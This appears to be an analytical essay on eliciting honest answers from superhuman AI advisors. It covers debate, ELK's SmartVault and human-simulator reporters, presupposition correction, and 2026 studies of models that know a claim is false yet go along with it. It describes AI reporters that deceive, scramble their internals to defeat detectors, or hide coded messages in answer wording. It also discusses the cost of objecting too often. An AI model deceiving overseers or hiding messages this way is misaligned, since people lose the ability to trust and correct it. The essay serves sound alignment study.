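Lechner and colleagues' other main result is that a judge's mistakes can do much more harm in learning from debate than wrong labels do in ordinary online learning. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the label after each guess, k wrong labels lead to about k extra mistakes in the long run. In learning from debate, for any number d above 1, there are problems on which the best learner makes d mistakes if the judge is always right, but at least some constant times d × k if the judge gets k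 verdicts wrong. If d is 10, and ignoring the constant, a judge who errs in 1% of rounds could lead the learner to err in 10%.

But these are also worst cases. The proofs let the environment choose the most awkward questions possible, which is the kind of assumption Lechner and colleagues object to in the PSPACE argument. The proofs show that a few bad verdicts can do disproportionate harm, but not how often this would happen with the questions doctors ask.

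## The view that the advisor should be trained to report what it knows

A debate helps the doctor only if the dispute depends on a point she can decide. Suppose drug B slowly scars the heart, but no test will show the damage for ten years. An advisor that has learned from millions of medical records may predict the heart failure correctly, but two AI systems arguing about drug B today might never reach anything she can observe. The remaining view is that developers should train the advisor to tell her what it knows about the patient's heart.

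*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) calls this problem ELK, short for the paper's title. An AI system's latent knowledge is what it must work out to make its predictions but doesn't include in them.

### A diamond guarded by cameras

Their example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. Its equipment is too complicated for people to operate well, so an AI system operates it. The main part of the system, the predictor, takes in the camera's video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera would record next if the vault carried out those actions. The system then chooses the sequence whose predicted video people would rate highest.

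People like videos in which the diamond stays on its pedestal. Some sequences of actions produce such a video by stopping the thief. Others do so by replacing the diamond with a fake or tampering with the camera, and many are too complicated for anyone to follow. The video looks the same to people either way, but the predictor has to keep track of the difference. If the camera is going to stop showing the room, the predictor can get the video right only by working out what the camera will show instead, and in that sense it "knows" about the tampering.

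More cameras would help for a while, but a capable enough security system might find plans that fool all of them. Christiano and colleagues would rather people ask the system, "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" than keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from it. If the answer is "no", people can reject the plan without understanding how the theft would work.

### Two reporters that give the same answers in training

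The developers add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language. They train it on cases that people fully understand, such as those where a weak AI system runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. They hope it will also answer correctly in cases that nobody understands.

Training could produce either of two reporters. A direct translator finds the answer in the predictor's model of the world. If that model records what is at each point in space, the direct translator finds the points the diamond occupies and checks whether they are on the pedestal. A human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to infer what a person who saw them would believe.

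| What happens | What people see | Correct answer to "Is the diamond there?" | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | the diamond | yes | yes | yes |
| A thief grabs it in plain view | an empty pedestal | no | no | no |
| A thief takes it and tapes a crooked photo over the lens | an obvious photo | no | no | no |
| A thief swaps it for a perfect fake | what looks like the diamond | no | no | yes |

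The training data contain only cases like those in the first three rows, where people can tell what happened. The two reporters score equally well on these cases, so we can't tell from the scores which one to expect.

If people label even a few cases wrongly, the human simulator scores better, because it copies their mistakes. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes someone who tests such a system by asking what happens if you break a mirror. The system works out that this person isn't superstitious and answers, "Nothing." When the person asks whether it is now completely honest, it uses the same method and says yes.

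Christiano and colleagues study the problem as a game. A builder proposes a way of training the reporter, and a breaker describes a conceivable situation in which that training would produce a dishonest reporter. A single plausible counterexample defeats the proposal, even if the situation is unlikely. They chose this standard because a method that works on today's systems might fail suddenly on much more capable ones. The counterexamples below therefore show that a method is not guaranteed to work, though it may still work in practice.

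### Questions with one clear answer

Christiano and colleagues ask for honest answers only to narrow questions, which already make sense to the person asking and would have one clear answer for anyone who understood what was going on. "Is the diamond in the room?" is narrow if a thief has run off with it, but not if someone has spent years replacing the diamond's carbon atoms one at a time, because the question then has no settled meaning.

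Narrow questions can still reveal a lot, because people can ask why things look the way they do. Suppose a chair looks the same at 7:06 as it did at 7:05, and the predictor's model contains only physical fields that never stop changing. If nobody touched the chair, "yes" is still the right answer to "Is this the same chair?", because being the same chair is why it looks the same. If someone replaced it with a lookalike, it would be plainly wrong to say that it looks the same because nothing happened to it. The system doesn't have to describe the replacement and could even attribute the resemblance to chance, as long as it doesn't give the ordinary explanation. The same kind of question would reveal that the happy people on a video are actors, or machines built to look like people.

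This might be enough because, if AI systems keep people safe and leave them free to learn, people can put off harder questions about what they want. Nobody needs correct answers in borderline cases where it is unclear whether people are alive and well, because something has already gone wrong by then. Christiano and colleagues sketch a plan in which a person uses mundane facts, such as whether she will have eaten, to choose which possible version of herself tomorrow should make the later decisions. That version chooses the next one, and so on, until one of them is wise enough to judge the long-term results.

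Subtle manipulation is a problem for this plan. They imagine a ten-second advertisement that leads a viewer, five years later, to devote himself to making paperclips. No narrow question about the day he saw it would reveal anything wrong. Their tentative solution is to consider the many other advertisements he would have found equally acceptable beforehand. If he would have cared little about paperclips after almost any of those, the AI system shouldn't treat his unusual conclusion as what he really wants. They say this idea needs much more work.

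Even if the argument succeeds, it is only about avoiding catastrophe, and a hospital needs more than that. Whether a dose is safe is often a borderline question that the doctor still has to decide.

### Helping people to answer harder questions

The developers could distinguish between the two reporters by training on cases that would fool an observer but whose true answer somebody knows. For example, a trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the others, and then label the case herself. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find, and she exploits number 9. The observers think only of numbers 12, 17 and 90, find nothing wrong, and say the diamond is safe, so a reporter that copies them gets the case wrong.

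But training could then produce a reporter that simulates a more careful observer who checks all hundred weaknesses. That reporter would answer every training question correctly and still miss an attack that relies on physics no human understands.

AI assistants could teach people that physics. Here Christiano and colleagues assume that debate and iterated amplification work as well as anyone could hope, so that people come to understand whatever the assistants can explain. Their counterexample is that explaining may take too much computing. Gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's numbers during training, may find useful patterns with far less computing than any process that people can follow. A system that predicts how proteins fold could well take less computing to train than one that can also explain why each protein folds as it does. Developers who can use only a little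 more computing than the predictor needed would get a reporter that simulates very well-informed people, and the predictor would still contain knowledge that those people lack. On this argument, even a perfect method of breaking questions into parts might not be enough.

A more speculative proposal skips the explaining. The developers would search for the change to people's picture of the world that most improves their predictions of the videos, and people would adopt it. But the new picture might not contain diamonds or robbers, so people could predict every video and still not know how to answer the question about the diamond.

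### Penalizing a reporter for simulating people

Other proposals aim to make training favor the direct translator even though both reporters will fit the training data. Developers can penalize some feature of the reporter, so that training favors reporters that answer well and incur little penalty.

One candidate is complexity. A human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, whereas a direct translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. But those definitions may get longer as the predictor's model gets bigger and stranger, while the human simulator stays the same size. For a large enough predictor, simulating a person could be simpler and faster than translating. Most of the counterexamples below assume this.

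In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which posed the problem, paid out $274,000 for ideas. Its *ELK prize results* describes 197 proposals, of which 32 won prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 received honorable mentions. A proposal could win without solving the problem, by getting past the counterexamples listed so far. The judges then presented further counterexamples to the main winning approaches.

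Several entrants proposed training another model to read the reporter's internal activity and predict what a person would say, including about cases where she is unsure. The developers would penalize the reporter if the predictions were good, because it would then probably be simulating her. The counterexample is a human simulator whose internal activity is scrambled so that no other model can use it. Scrambling adds complexity, but if simulating a person is much simpler than translating, a scrambled simulator is still simpler than a direct translator.

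Christiano and colleagues considered penalizing a reporter for waiting until late in the predictor's computation. A direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that the thief takes the diamond, but a human simulator has to wait for the finished video, in case a clue appears later, such as a tear in a screen the thief put in front of the camera. The penalty can fail if a very competent thief first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond forever, and will steal the diamond only if he can do so undetected. Once he has rigged the camera, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether he will take it is still uncertain. A reporter that stops as soon as it can settle either question answers sooner than the direct translator, and answers wrongly.

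A related idea is to reward reporters whose answers vary with what actually happens, since a human simulator gives the same answers about any two situations that look the same on video. But a dishonest reporter can make its answers vary by picking at random among the explanations that fit the video.

### Making predictions depend on the answers

The most common type of prizewinning proposal was to train the advisor to give answers that help a second AI system perform some task, such as predicting the rest of the video. The second system can learn about the room only through a set of questions and answers. If the answers leave out that the diamond is a fake, the second system won't foresee that the diamond will crack an hour later. Honest answers should therefore be more useful, and training should favor them.

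The reporter could instead hide a code in its answers. "The diamond is there", "It's there", "Yes, it's there" and "Yes" all mean the same thing, so the choice among them conveys two bits. Twenty such answers convey forty bits, enough to specify one of about a trillion messages. The second system can learn the code without the people reading the answers noticing. The reporter can also encode information by answering arbitrarily whenever people don't know the right answer.

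Developers can make this harder by allowing only a few possible replies to each question, as in the low-bandwidth oracle, and by checking that the answers are consistent. But the reporter could still encode messages in claims about facts that nothing else depends on, such as facts about the dark side of the moon. Leaving out irrelevant questions would prevent that. Yet wherever tampering is possible, many relevant facts can't be determined from the video either, including whether anyone tampered with the camera, and the reporter can encode messages in its answers about those. The Alignment Research Center considered this a substantial extra assumption, so proposals that only this counterexample defeated won prizes.

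In another version, the predictor uses a simulated person to do part of its reasoning. It translates its state into her terms, lets her reason from there, and translates her conclusions back. This doesn't help a human simulator, which has already worked out what she would think. But the predictor may get more useful reasoning from her by giving her a false description. For example, it could describe a room with a computer running a calculation that the predictor needs, and make what happens next depend on the output. She would then spend her time on the calculation, and her beliefs would have almost nothing to do with the real room.

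Rewarding answers that help real people predict the video is simpler but favors the human simulator. If a fake diamond will look perfect all year, the false answer "The diamond is on the pedestal" leads people to predict the video correctly.

### Comparing answers across many cases

An answer that looks reasonable by itself may look suspicious next to others. Christiano and colleagues give an example in which the vault's computer repeatedly accesses one location in its memory. The predictor knows that this has a 49% chance of leading to tampering with the camera. People can see the repeated access but think it means nothing. There is also a 1% chance that the vault really stops the thief, so the diamond will look safe about half the time.

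People think tampering and a successful defense are equally unlikely, so whenever the diamond looks safe, the human simulator treats them as equally good explanations. It hardly ever gives both, because either one is enough.

| Reporter | Says there was tampering | Says the vault stopped the thief | Says both | Expected for both if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | about 0.5% | about 0.5% |
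| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | almost never | about 6% |

People can detect the human simulator from the missing 6%, even without knowing the truth about any single case. A hospital could look for similar patterns by asking its advisor about thousands of patients.

A dishonest reporter might learn which patterns people look for and adjust its answers to match. Christiano and colleagues suspect that this is always possible, but they call their argument "very far from watertight". Adjusting its answers this way might take more computation than answering honestly, in which case a penalty on computing time would favor honesty.

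If they had to use a powerful system at short notice, they would train many different reporters and reject a plan if any of them reported tampering. A faulty reporter will probably say what people would have thought anyway, so it makes sense to take an alarming report seriously even if only one reporter gives it. This reasoning fails if the developers have rewarded any of the reporters for raising alarms.

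The three disagreed about how hard the problem is, but Christiano would have given perhaps a 50% chance that a solution exists that works even in the worst case. (The impossibility theorem about training for honesty, by Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, came later, as did experiments that read a model's internal states.)

### Concepts that the advisor doesn't have

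A direct translator needs to match the concepts in a question to something in the AI system's own model of the world. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* points out that a concept like "tree" may not exist in that model. This needn't be a serious problem, because an advisor that models the world as atoms could still work out which atoms make up a tree, and "Is there a tree in the garden?" would have a true answer.

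The problem is more serious when the concept doesn't match anything in the world. Before doctors accepted that germs cause disease, many blamed miasma, or bad air. Suppose one of them could ask a modern advisor, "Which drain is the miasma coming from?" The question falsely presupposes that miasma exists, so the right reply is a corrective answer: "There is no miasma."

The question "Is there miasma in this house?" technically avoids the problem, because it has a true direct answer, "no". But a doctor who hears that answer may decide the house is safe and move healthy people in with the sick.

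Christiano and colleagues discuss how an advisor should answer people who think that miasma causes flu. If ten guests fall ill after a party, and miasma is the only explanation people have for such outbreaks, they think the advisor should say that miasma was present, because something real does cause the outbreaks. If someone poisoned the guests, it should say that miasma wasn't the cause. They wouldn't count a mistake here against any proposal, since the concept of miasma is too vague for these questions to have clear answers.

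Their reply treats "miasma" as a name for whatever causes such outbreaks. That helps a doctor predict who will fall ill next, but not decide how to respond, since she may clean the drains when she should be isolating the patients. She would be helped far more by the answer "There is no miasma", followed by an explanation of germs. Yet if doctors who believed in miasma had labeled the training answers, they would have marked that answer wrong. Nobody can say with confidence which of today's medical concepts are similarly mistaken.

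Christiano and colleagues worry most about models whose workings people wouldn't recognize as concepts. They don't think this makes the problem hopeless. If aliens gave us the program that runs our universe, we might take only a few years to find the tables and chairs in it, even if writing it ourselves would have taken tens of thousands of years. The right match between the program's parts and our concepts might be obvious once we saw it. But they haven't found a procedure for recognizing the right match in any model, which is what they want.

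### Making answers true by changing what the words mean

A deeper objection from logic is that a reporter could translate the predictor's model honestly and still mislead people because it matches parts of the model to the wrong words.

Suppose the reporter interprets "the diamond" as "a diamond-shaped patch in the video, with no visible sign of tampering". Then "The diamond is on the pedestal" correctly describes the predictor's model whenever people would think the diamond is there. The reporter gets every labeled case right but is wrong about the perfect fake. It doesn't use a model of human reasoning, so a test designed to catch human simulators might miss it.

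The same problem arises for concepts other than diamonds. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard formal language of mathematics, has an interpretation that makes them all true. The interpretation assigns an object to each name and a set of objects to each property, and logic doesn't restrict which objects these are. A large network contains many numbers that could serve as the objects. The people training the reporter supply sentences they believe, and gradient descent searches for a dictionary that makes those sentences true. There may be many such dictionaries, but people want only the one in which "diamond" means diamond.

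More labeled cases would rule out dictionaries that fit by coincidence, but not the one above, because the labels depend on what people can see.

Another reply is that a few facts may be enough to identify a diamond. The developers could search the predictor's model for something rare, hard and sparkly that comes from deep in the Earth, then check whether everything else people know about diamonds is also true of it. If it were, that would be good evidence for the dictionary, since nobody had adjusted it to fit those further facts. Christiano and colleagues find this promising, but the search has to exclude human simulators from the start, and they aren't sure there is a simple way to do that.

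They were more excited about asking why a reporter's answers fit together. People expect a diamond that is in the room after ten minutes to be there after eleven. If the reporter uses the right dictionary, its answers might match this expectation because one part of the network represents the diamond at ten minutes and directly influences another part that represents it at eleven. If the reporter is a human simulator, its answers match because it searched for a story that people would find coherent. The difference seems real, but they admitted they couldn't yet say what counts as a reason or how to use one in training.

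Developers could also train a reporter for a simple predictor, where the honest dictionary may be the easiest one to learn, and update the reporter in small steps as the predictor grows. The Alignment Research Center gave prizes for this idea too. Its counterexample is a predictor that gradually comes to rely on a second, quite different way of predicting, which the old dictionary doesn't cover. Writing a new dictionary for that method could be harder than simulating people, so the reporter might end up honest about only some of what the predictor knows.

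The objection seems right about training based only on a reporter's answers. Someone who examined the network itself could in principle reject the false dictionary, because it points to the predicted video instead of whatever the predictor uses to track the diamond. That would be easy if a single artificial neuron represented the diamond. But Christiano and colleagues warn that in the hard cases a human concept may correspond to a very complicated function of the whole network, and a reporter could then invent the structure the examiner was looking for.

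## Will an advisor say that a question is badly posed?

Even if the advisor reports what it knows and means the same thing by "drug" and "safe" as the doctor does, she can still ask a question that has no good answer. The less she knows about the subject, the more likely she is to do this and the less likely she is to notice.

On the machine-checking view, the person asking has to notice that a question is badly posed. A proof checker tests a proof of whatever statement it receives, so when an AI system proved the easier of two versions of an Erdős problem, people had to spot the difference. An advisor designed to be honest would do some of this work itself. If a doctor asks which drain the miasma is coming from, the advisor should tell her that there is no miasma, which she could never learn by rereading her own question. Scientist AI's Predictor would do perhaps half of this, because she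 could infer from a low probability that her statement is probably wrong, but not why.

Both attitudes appear in *Safe questions to ask an Oracle?*, a forum thread in which the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University, asked for suggestions. One commenter wanted proofs that a machine can check. Another wanted to ask the oracle how to make it safer to operate, which relies on the oracle to find whatever its operators have overlooked. A third pointed out that the oracle might interpret a sentence differently from the person who typed it, so no question is safe until people have tested how the oracle interprets English.

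### When a correct "none" leaves the mistake in place

A doctor asks an AI advisor, "On which day of the week should this patient take drug B?", not knowing that the drug would seriously harm the patient. The question presupposes that the patient should take drug B weekly, and naming any day would imply that this is right. The advisor should instead tell the doctor that the patient shouldn't take drug B at all.

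At least no direct answer to this question is true, so an advisor that never says anything false can't name a day. In 1978, Kaplan, in *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions*, described a weaker kind of assumption that lacks this protection. He calls a statement a presumption of a question if every direct answer except one implies it. (Strictly, his definition includes presuppositions, which every direct answer implies.)

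For example, suppose someone asks how many Bloody Marys Bill drank at a banquet. An answer of one or more implies that there was hard liquor there, but "zero" doesn't. If there was no liquor, "zero" is a true and complete answer, yet the asker will probably conclude that Bill chose not to drink any. We can tell that she believes there was liquor, because otherwise she would already know the answer and have no reason to ask.

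The same thing could happen in the hospital. The doctor asks, "Which of the antidotes in our pharmacy are safe for a child?" and the advisor replies, "None." That is true if the pharmacy has no antidotes, but the doctor concludes that the pharmacy's antidotes are all unsafe for children. She tries another treatment when she should be sending to another hospital for an antidote. Kaplan argues that such a reply reinforces the mistake, because people expect a cooperative speaker to correct them and take silence as agreement.

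In another of his examples, someone asks a database which students failed a course in spring 1977 and gets an empty list. The user then asks whether anyone failed (no), how many people passed (zero), and finally whether the course took place that spring (no). Kaplan calls this "stonewalling", although all four replies are correct.

Adding "or none of them" to a list of answers gives a question a true direct answer, but that answer doesn't explain why the others are wrong. If a user asks which antidote in the pharmacy is safe and the advisor answers "none", the user learns that the pharmacy has no safe antidote, but not whether its antidotes are unsafe or it has no antidotes at all.

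Kaplan built a database program, CO-OP, that finds the false assumption in a question. It treats "Which students got Fs in linguistics courses?" as a chain of four linked sets: students, Fs, courses and linguistics. If no students match, the program looks up the nine shorter connected pieces of the chain, including "students that got Fs" and "linguistics courses". If the database contains no linguistics courses, the program replies, "I don't know of any linguistics courses." This reply also answers the original question, since it implies that no student got an F in a linguistics course.

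CO-OP works out what to look up from the wording of the question, so it needs no special knowledge of universities. A doctor could use the same method with a truthful but unhelpful advisor by asking about the parts of her question whenever the advisor answers "none", "zero" or "no".

The definition of a presumption is too broad for an advisor to use in deciding what to correct. "Did Sandy pass the exam?" has two direct answers, so anything that "yes" implies is a presumption, including that Sandy passed. Correcting that presumption means answering "no". The belief that Sandy took the exam might be worth correcting, but the definition doesn't distinguish it from the others, and Kaplan concedes that the definition "leaves much to be desired as a computational theory".

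### Questions with no settled meaning

Decision analysts, who help companies make choices under uncertainty, have a way to find unclear questions before anyone answers them. SmartOrg's *Decision Analysis for the Professional* (2021) calls it the clairvoyance test. It uses an imaginary clairvoyant who can look up any fact, even about the future, but has no expertise and can't analyze anything. A question is clear if he could answer it immediately, without having to ask something first.

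Suppose a manager asks him what production costs will be in 2010. He would have to ask whether she means today's dollars or 2010 dollars, and whether to include depreciation and fixed costs. SmartOrg calls the test "surprisingly difficult to pass".

"Is drug A safe for long-term use?" also fails the clairvoyant test, because the clairvoyant would want to know the dose, how many years, and what counts as harm. An advisor might take "long-term" to mean one year and reply "yes" when the doctor is planning for ten. The reply is true on the advisor's reading, but she can't tell from it which reading that was. This problem may be harder to notice with a clever advisor than with a stupid one, because the clever one will usually guess correctly what she meant.

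In the oracle thread, one commenter proposed beginning every question with a limit, such as "Consuming no more than 100 kWh of energy". Others objected that energy is never destroyed, so it isn't clear what counts as consuming it, and that any action eventually affects far more than 100 kWh. The commenter then asked whether an AI system would treat this as a loophole or would say that it didn't know what the phrase meant and do nothing. The commenters didn't settle this. It would be dangerous for an advisor to exploit the loophole, and people who hold the honest-advisor view hope it would ask for a definition instead.

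Answers can be unclear in the same way. In SmartOrg's semifictional example, a company's head of marketing says a competitor is "quite likely" to bid higher. He means 60 to 80 percent, but the company's president takes him to mean 90 to 95 percent. A doctor who wants to know how likely a side effect is should therefore ask for a number.

She can apply the clairvoyance test before asking her question, without knowing the answer. But it finds only the ambiguities she can think of. If drug A comes in two forms that medicine hasn't yet learned to tell apart, she won't imagine the clairvoyant asking which one she means. And "Should I tell the patient tonight?" fails the test in any wording that leaves the judgment to the clairvoyant, because he has no judgment to apply.

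### Asking which question to ask

A question can be clear and rest on no false assumptions but still be the wrong one to ask, as when the doctor's list leaves out drug D. One appealing remedy is to have the advisor choose the question.

Markosian (1997), in *The Paradox of the Question*, tells a story about philosophers who try this. An angel offers to answer one question truthfully. If they ask what the best question is, they will have used up their turn. If they ask for the answer to the best question, the angel might say "seven", which would mean nothing to them. So they ask for both at once, as a pair. Call their question P:

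- Which pair consists of the best question for us to ask and the answer to that question?

The angel replies that it is the pair of the question they just asked and the answer he is now giving, and then he disappears. Markosian remarks that they would have done better to ask whether to check a car's oil when the engine is hot or cold.

Sider (1997), in *On the Paradox of the Question*, argues that the angel got it wrong. He measures a question by how much people would benefit from having it answered, and the argument goes roughly as follows:

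1. Suppose P is the best question. Then its answer is a pair X made up of P and P's own answer, so X = (P, X). That tells the philosophers nothing, and almost any other question would have been better. So P isn't the best question.
2. Suppose some other question Q is the best, and its answer is A. Then the answer to P is (Q, A). The philosophers would learn A, just as if they had asked Q, and would also learn that Q was the best question to ask. So P is at least as good as Q, and Q isn't better than every other question.

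It follows that no question is better than all the others. P presupposes that one is, so it is badly posed. Wasserman and Whitcomb (2011), in *The Paradox of the Question*, say that the angel should have given the corrective answer that there is no such pair. The philosophers could in principle have worked this out before the angel came back, but in the story a roomful of experts misses it.

Sider then changes P to ask for a pair containing *one of* the best questions, which removes the false presupposition but not the paradox. If the new question is one of the best, then one of its possible answers is again a useless pair containing itself. "What is the solution to world hunger?" carries no such risk, so the new question seems not to be one of the best. But if it isn't one of the best, the pair must contain some other question, and the risk disappears. The philosophers would then learn the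 answer to one of the best questions, so the new question seems just as good as that one.

Sider didn't know how to resolve this. Wasserman and Whitcomb suggest that there may be no best questions, since for every question there could be a better one. They also point out that the risk isn't limited to Sider's question, since the angel could truthfully say that the solution to world hunger is the solution to world hunger.

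I find that second point more important for advisors than the paradox.

 

Markosian's angel promises to tell the truth but not to help, and most designs for honest advisors have the same limit. Christiano and colleagues, for instance, ask for honesty only about narrow questions, which don't include "What should I be asking?"

Several philosophers have tried to word a question so carefully that the angel's mood wouldn't matter. Sider would ask for a true statement that people would benefit most from hearing. Varzi (2001), in *The Best Question*, would ask for a long list of truths with the most beneficial ones first, in case people must learn something within a year to avoid blowing up the planet. But the angel could speak ever more slowly, so that nobody lives to hear the end of the first item. Varzi concludes that anyone who suspects the angel of mischief has to accept some risk.

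Wasserman and Whitcomb try to word the question so that unhelpful replies would be false. They would ask the angel for something that they would benefit from hearing about at least as much as from anything else he could tell them. Suppose he replies "Darrel", a name he has just made up for such a thing. He has then told them about Darrel without benefiting them, so his reply is false and an honest angel can't give it. This is ingenious, but it needs an advisor that is strictly truthful and knows what is good for people. The angel may also be able to say truthfully that no such thing exists, if there is always something better he could tell them.

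Users of a real advisor can ask more than one question, as a commenter in the oracle thread pointed out when someone raised the paradox. The doctor can ask, "Is there a better drug that I haven't listed?", hear about drug D, and then ask about its risks. She is requesting much less than the best question, and her first question has a definite answer once she says what she means by "better".

### A year of questions to a database

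The oldest evidence on how often this matters comes from an IBM question-answering system whose database held records about land, such as parcels, zones and owners. In *A Note on the Utility of Computing Inferences*, Damerau (1981) went through all 788 queries that people put to the system in 1978, its first full year of operation, to find out how often a program like CO-OP would have given a better answer.

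| Queries | Number |
|---|---|
| All queries | 788 |
| Contained presuppositions or presumptions of Kaplan's kind | 257 |
| Got the reply "Nothing in the data base" | 61 |
| Got that reply and contained such assumptions | 11 |
| Same, leaving out assumptions that are almost always true | 6 |

Damerau left out assumptions that users were unlikely to get wrong, such as that a certain street exists. About a third of the queries assumed something, but a program that checked assumptions after an empty reply would have helped with at most 6 queries, or less than 1%. He concluded that IBM should spend its time on other improvements.

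The count doesn't cover queries that got an answer despite a false assumption. In an example Damerau credits to a colleague, Warren Plath, someone asks which zone parcels 5 and 6 are in, and the system replies "R5" because parcel 5 is in that zone. If parcel 6 isn't in the database, the user may wrongly conclude that it is in R5 too.

In a reply printed with the note, Joshi and Kaplan suggested that the users must have known the database thoroughly. They added that a misleading answer can matter a lot even if such answers are rare. For example, someone might ask whether any parcels owned by large businesses in a certain area pay property taxes. If the answer is "no" only because large businesses own no parcels there, it could still start an investigation. Damerau agreed that his users knew the data well, and said that such users tend to check strange answers by asking a follow-up question.

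People who consult a superhuman advisor, by contrast, know much less about the subject than the advisor, and a wrong impression may not seem strange to them. We can therefore infer little from the 1% figure about how often their questions would go wrong.

### Whether language models object

*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested this with about 13,000 true and false claims about health, science and general knowledge. The researchers turned each claim into five queries. The first asks neutrally whether the claim is true, the next two express increasingly confident belief in it, the fourth requests an article supporting it, and the fifth demands one. They gave the queries to six language models, with reasoning (working through a problem in writing before answering) switched on, turned down or switched off. Another language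 model judged whether each response agreed with the claim.

Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, but the reasoning models still failed to challenge 26–42% of the false claims, and 37–70% when told to write an article. They were also less likely to take a neutral position, so they made their mistakes more confidently.

The 26–42% is an average over all five versions, including the neutral one, which presupposes nothing. It therefore mixes two failures that matter differently here, since a model may not know that a claim is false, or may know and not say so. The version that demands a supporting article also asks the model to argue one side, which someone might do knowing that the claim is doubtful. The models date from 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

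To see what went wrong, Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses in which two of the models supported false claims. In 57% of these, the model expressed uncertainty in its reasoning. In 43%, it selected or misrepresented facts to favor the claim, and in about 12% it made up evidence, almost always when the user asked for an article.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, distinguished failing to recognize a false statement from recognizing it but not correcting it. They presented each of 300 false statements to eight models, first alone and then within a routine task that included some background, a required format and an instruction discouraging unrequested comments. In a hospital, such a task might be to turn some notes into a leaflet with five bullet points and nothing added. The researchers counted how often a model went along with a statement in the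 task that it had corrected when the statement appeared alone.

| Model | Corrected the statement by itself | Of those, went along with it in a task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 289 of 300 | 259 (90%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 240 of 300 | 199 (83%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 297 of 300 | 92 (31%) |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 296 of 300 | 57 (19%) |

The other four models fell between these extremes. The last column includes only statements that the same model had corrected, so ignorance can't explain the results. But the instruction against comments may explain much of the silence, since a model that said nothing was doing what the user asked. Chen and colleagues also tried up to ten versions of the task for each statement, so the chance of silence on any single request may be lower than these percentages.

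They also looked inside one small model, Qwen3.5-9B. Its internal representation of the false statement was almost identical in the two settings, and so was a measure of how unexpected the words were to the model. They take this to mean that the model detects the error in both settings and that the task changes only how it responds. Identical words would probably produce similar measurements anyway, so this is weaker evidence than the table.

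The researchers also computed the average difference between the model's internal states when it corrected a statement and when it went along with one, then added that difference to its internal states while it was writing. This raised its correction rate from 0% to 58.2%. Making the model more argumentative could also raise this rate, so the researchers' method is useful only if the model still accepts true statements.

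When a question leaves something out, the advisor should instead ask for the missing detail. If the doctor asks for the maximum dose, for example, the advisor may need to ask whether she means per day or per injection. Sathyanathan and colleagues cite two 2025 studies (Kirichenko et al.; Zeng et al.) which found that reasoning models are less likely than other models to decline unanswerable questions. Failing to ask the doctor what she means is a slightly different failure, because her question is easy to answer once she completes it.

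It may have a similar cause, though. Sathyanathan and colleagues suggest that developers train reasoning models to produce a single correct final answer. Suppose 80% of doctors who ask for a drug's maximum dose mean the maximum daily dose. A model that always gives the daily dose scores 80%, while one that always replies with a clarifying question scores zero unless the developers give credit for that.

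### The cost of objecting too often

Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (August 2026) reported in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* that making models better at catching false presuppositions usually makes them worse at answering sound questions. They compared several methods on four sets of questions. Some tell the model to look for false presuppositions, while others have it list the presuppositions and check each one. The methods that caught the most false presuppositions tended to reject the most true ones.

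The problem was in the checking step. Wang and colleagues gave models the correct list of presuppositions and asked only whether each was true. On questions about cancer, Gemini 3 Flash, without any outside documents, rejected 93 of 100 false presuppositions but accepted only 38 of 116 true ones. With reasoning switched on, it accepted 25 of the true ones. It did better on simple questions built from a database of facts, rejecting 277 of 300 false presuppositions and accepting 222 of 300 true ones.

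How much this matters depends on how many questions have false presuppositions. Wang and colleagues found them in about 13 of 100 real questions that people had asked chatbots. The table shows roughly what would happen to 100 such questions if each had one presupposition and Gemini checked it at the rates above.

| Rates taken from | Correct objections (out of 13) | Mistaken objections (out of 87) | Share of objections that are correct |
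|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer questions | 12 | 58 | 17% |
| Simple factual questions | 12 | 23 | 35% |

Wang and colleagues scored each method on questions with false presuppositions and on questions without them, and weighted the scores by 13% and 87%. Simply answering the question had the best combined score, even though it rarely catches a false presupposition.

This weighting counts a point lost on a sound question the same as a point lost on a misguided one. That seems wrong for a hospital, where missing a false presupposition may lead to a death, while a mistaken objection may waste a minute. At the cancer rates, objecting is worthwhile if a missed false presupposition is more than about five times as bad as a mistaken objection. However, doctors who find that five in six objections are mistaken will soon stop reading them. Wang and colleagues also caution that false presuppositions may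 be more common in laypeople's medical questions than in general chat, where they found a rate of 13%.

An advisor with far more knowledge than today's models should be much better at checking presuppositions, so this problem should shrink. But the doctor would still have to decide whether to believe an objection, since an advisor trying to steer her away from drug A could falsely tell her that her question rests on a mistake. Some objections are easy to check because they identify one specific statement. For example, she can look to see whether the pharmacy has any antidotes. A nineteenth-century doctor would have found it much harder to check the objection that there is no miasma.

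### An experiment with an invented disease

To test whether an advisor will correct people who know less than it does, experimenters need false beliefs that they know are false. When the advisor knows more than any expert, experimenters may be unable to identify such beliefs about a real subject, but they could invent a subject and decide what is true in it.

Suppose a program simulates a disease, a dozen drugs and a million patients, using rules that appear in no textbook. The advisor studies the simulated records. Real doctors get a short handbook containing several deliberately false statements, then question the advisor to decide how to treat new simulated patients. The experimenters can look up the truth in the program, but the doctors couldn't know it from their training.

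The test could borrow from the studies above:

1. Ask the advisor directly about each planted statement, and keep only those that it correctly calls false. As in Chen and colleagues' study, any later silence then can't be due to ignorance.
2. Build the same statements into questions as presuppositions, as presumptions and as part of routine tasks. Add questions with a missing detail, and lists that leave out the best drug.
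3. Pair every defective question with a sound one that looks like it, to count mistaken objections too.
4. Repeat all this with weaker and stronger advisors, and with doctors who know more or less about the disease.

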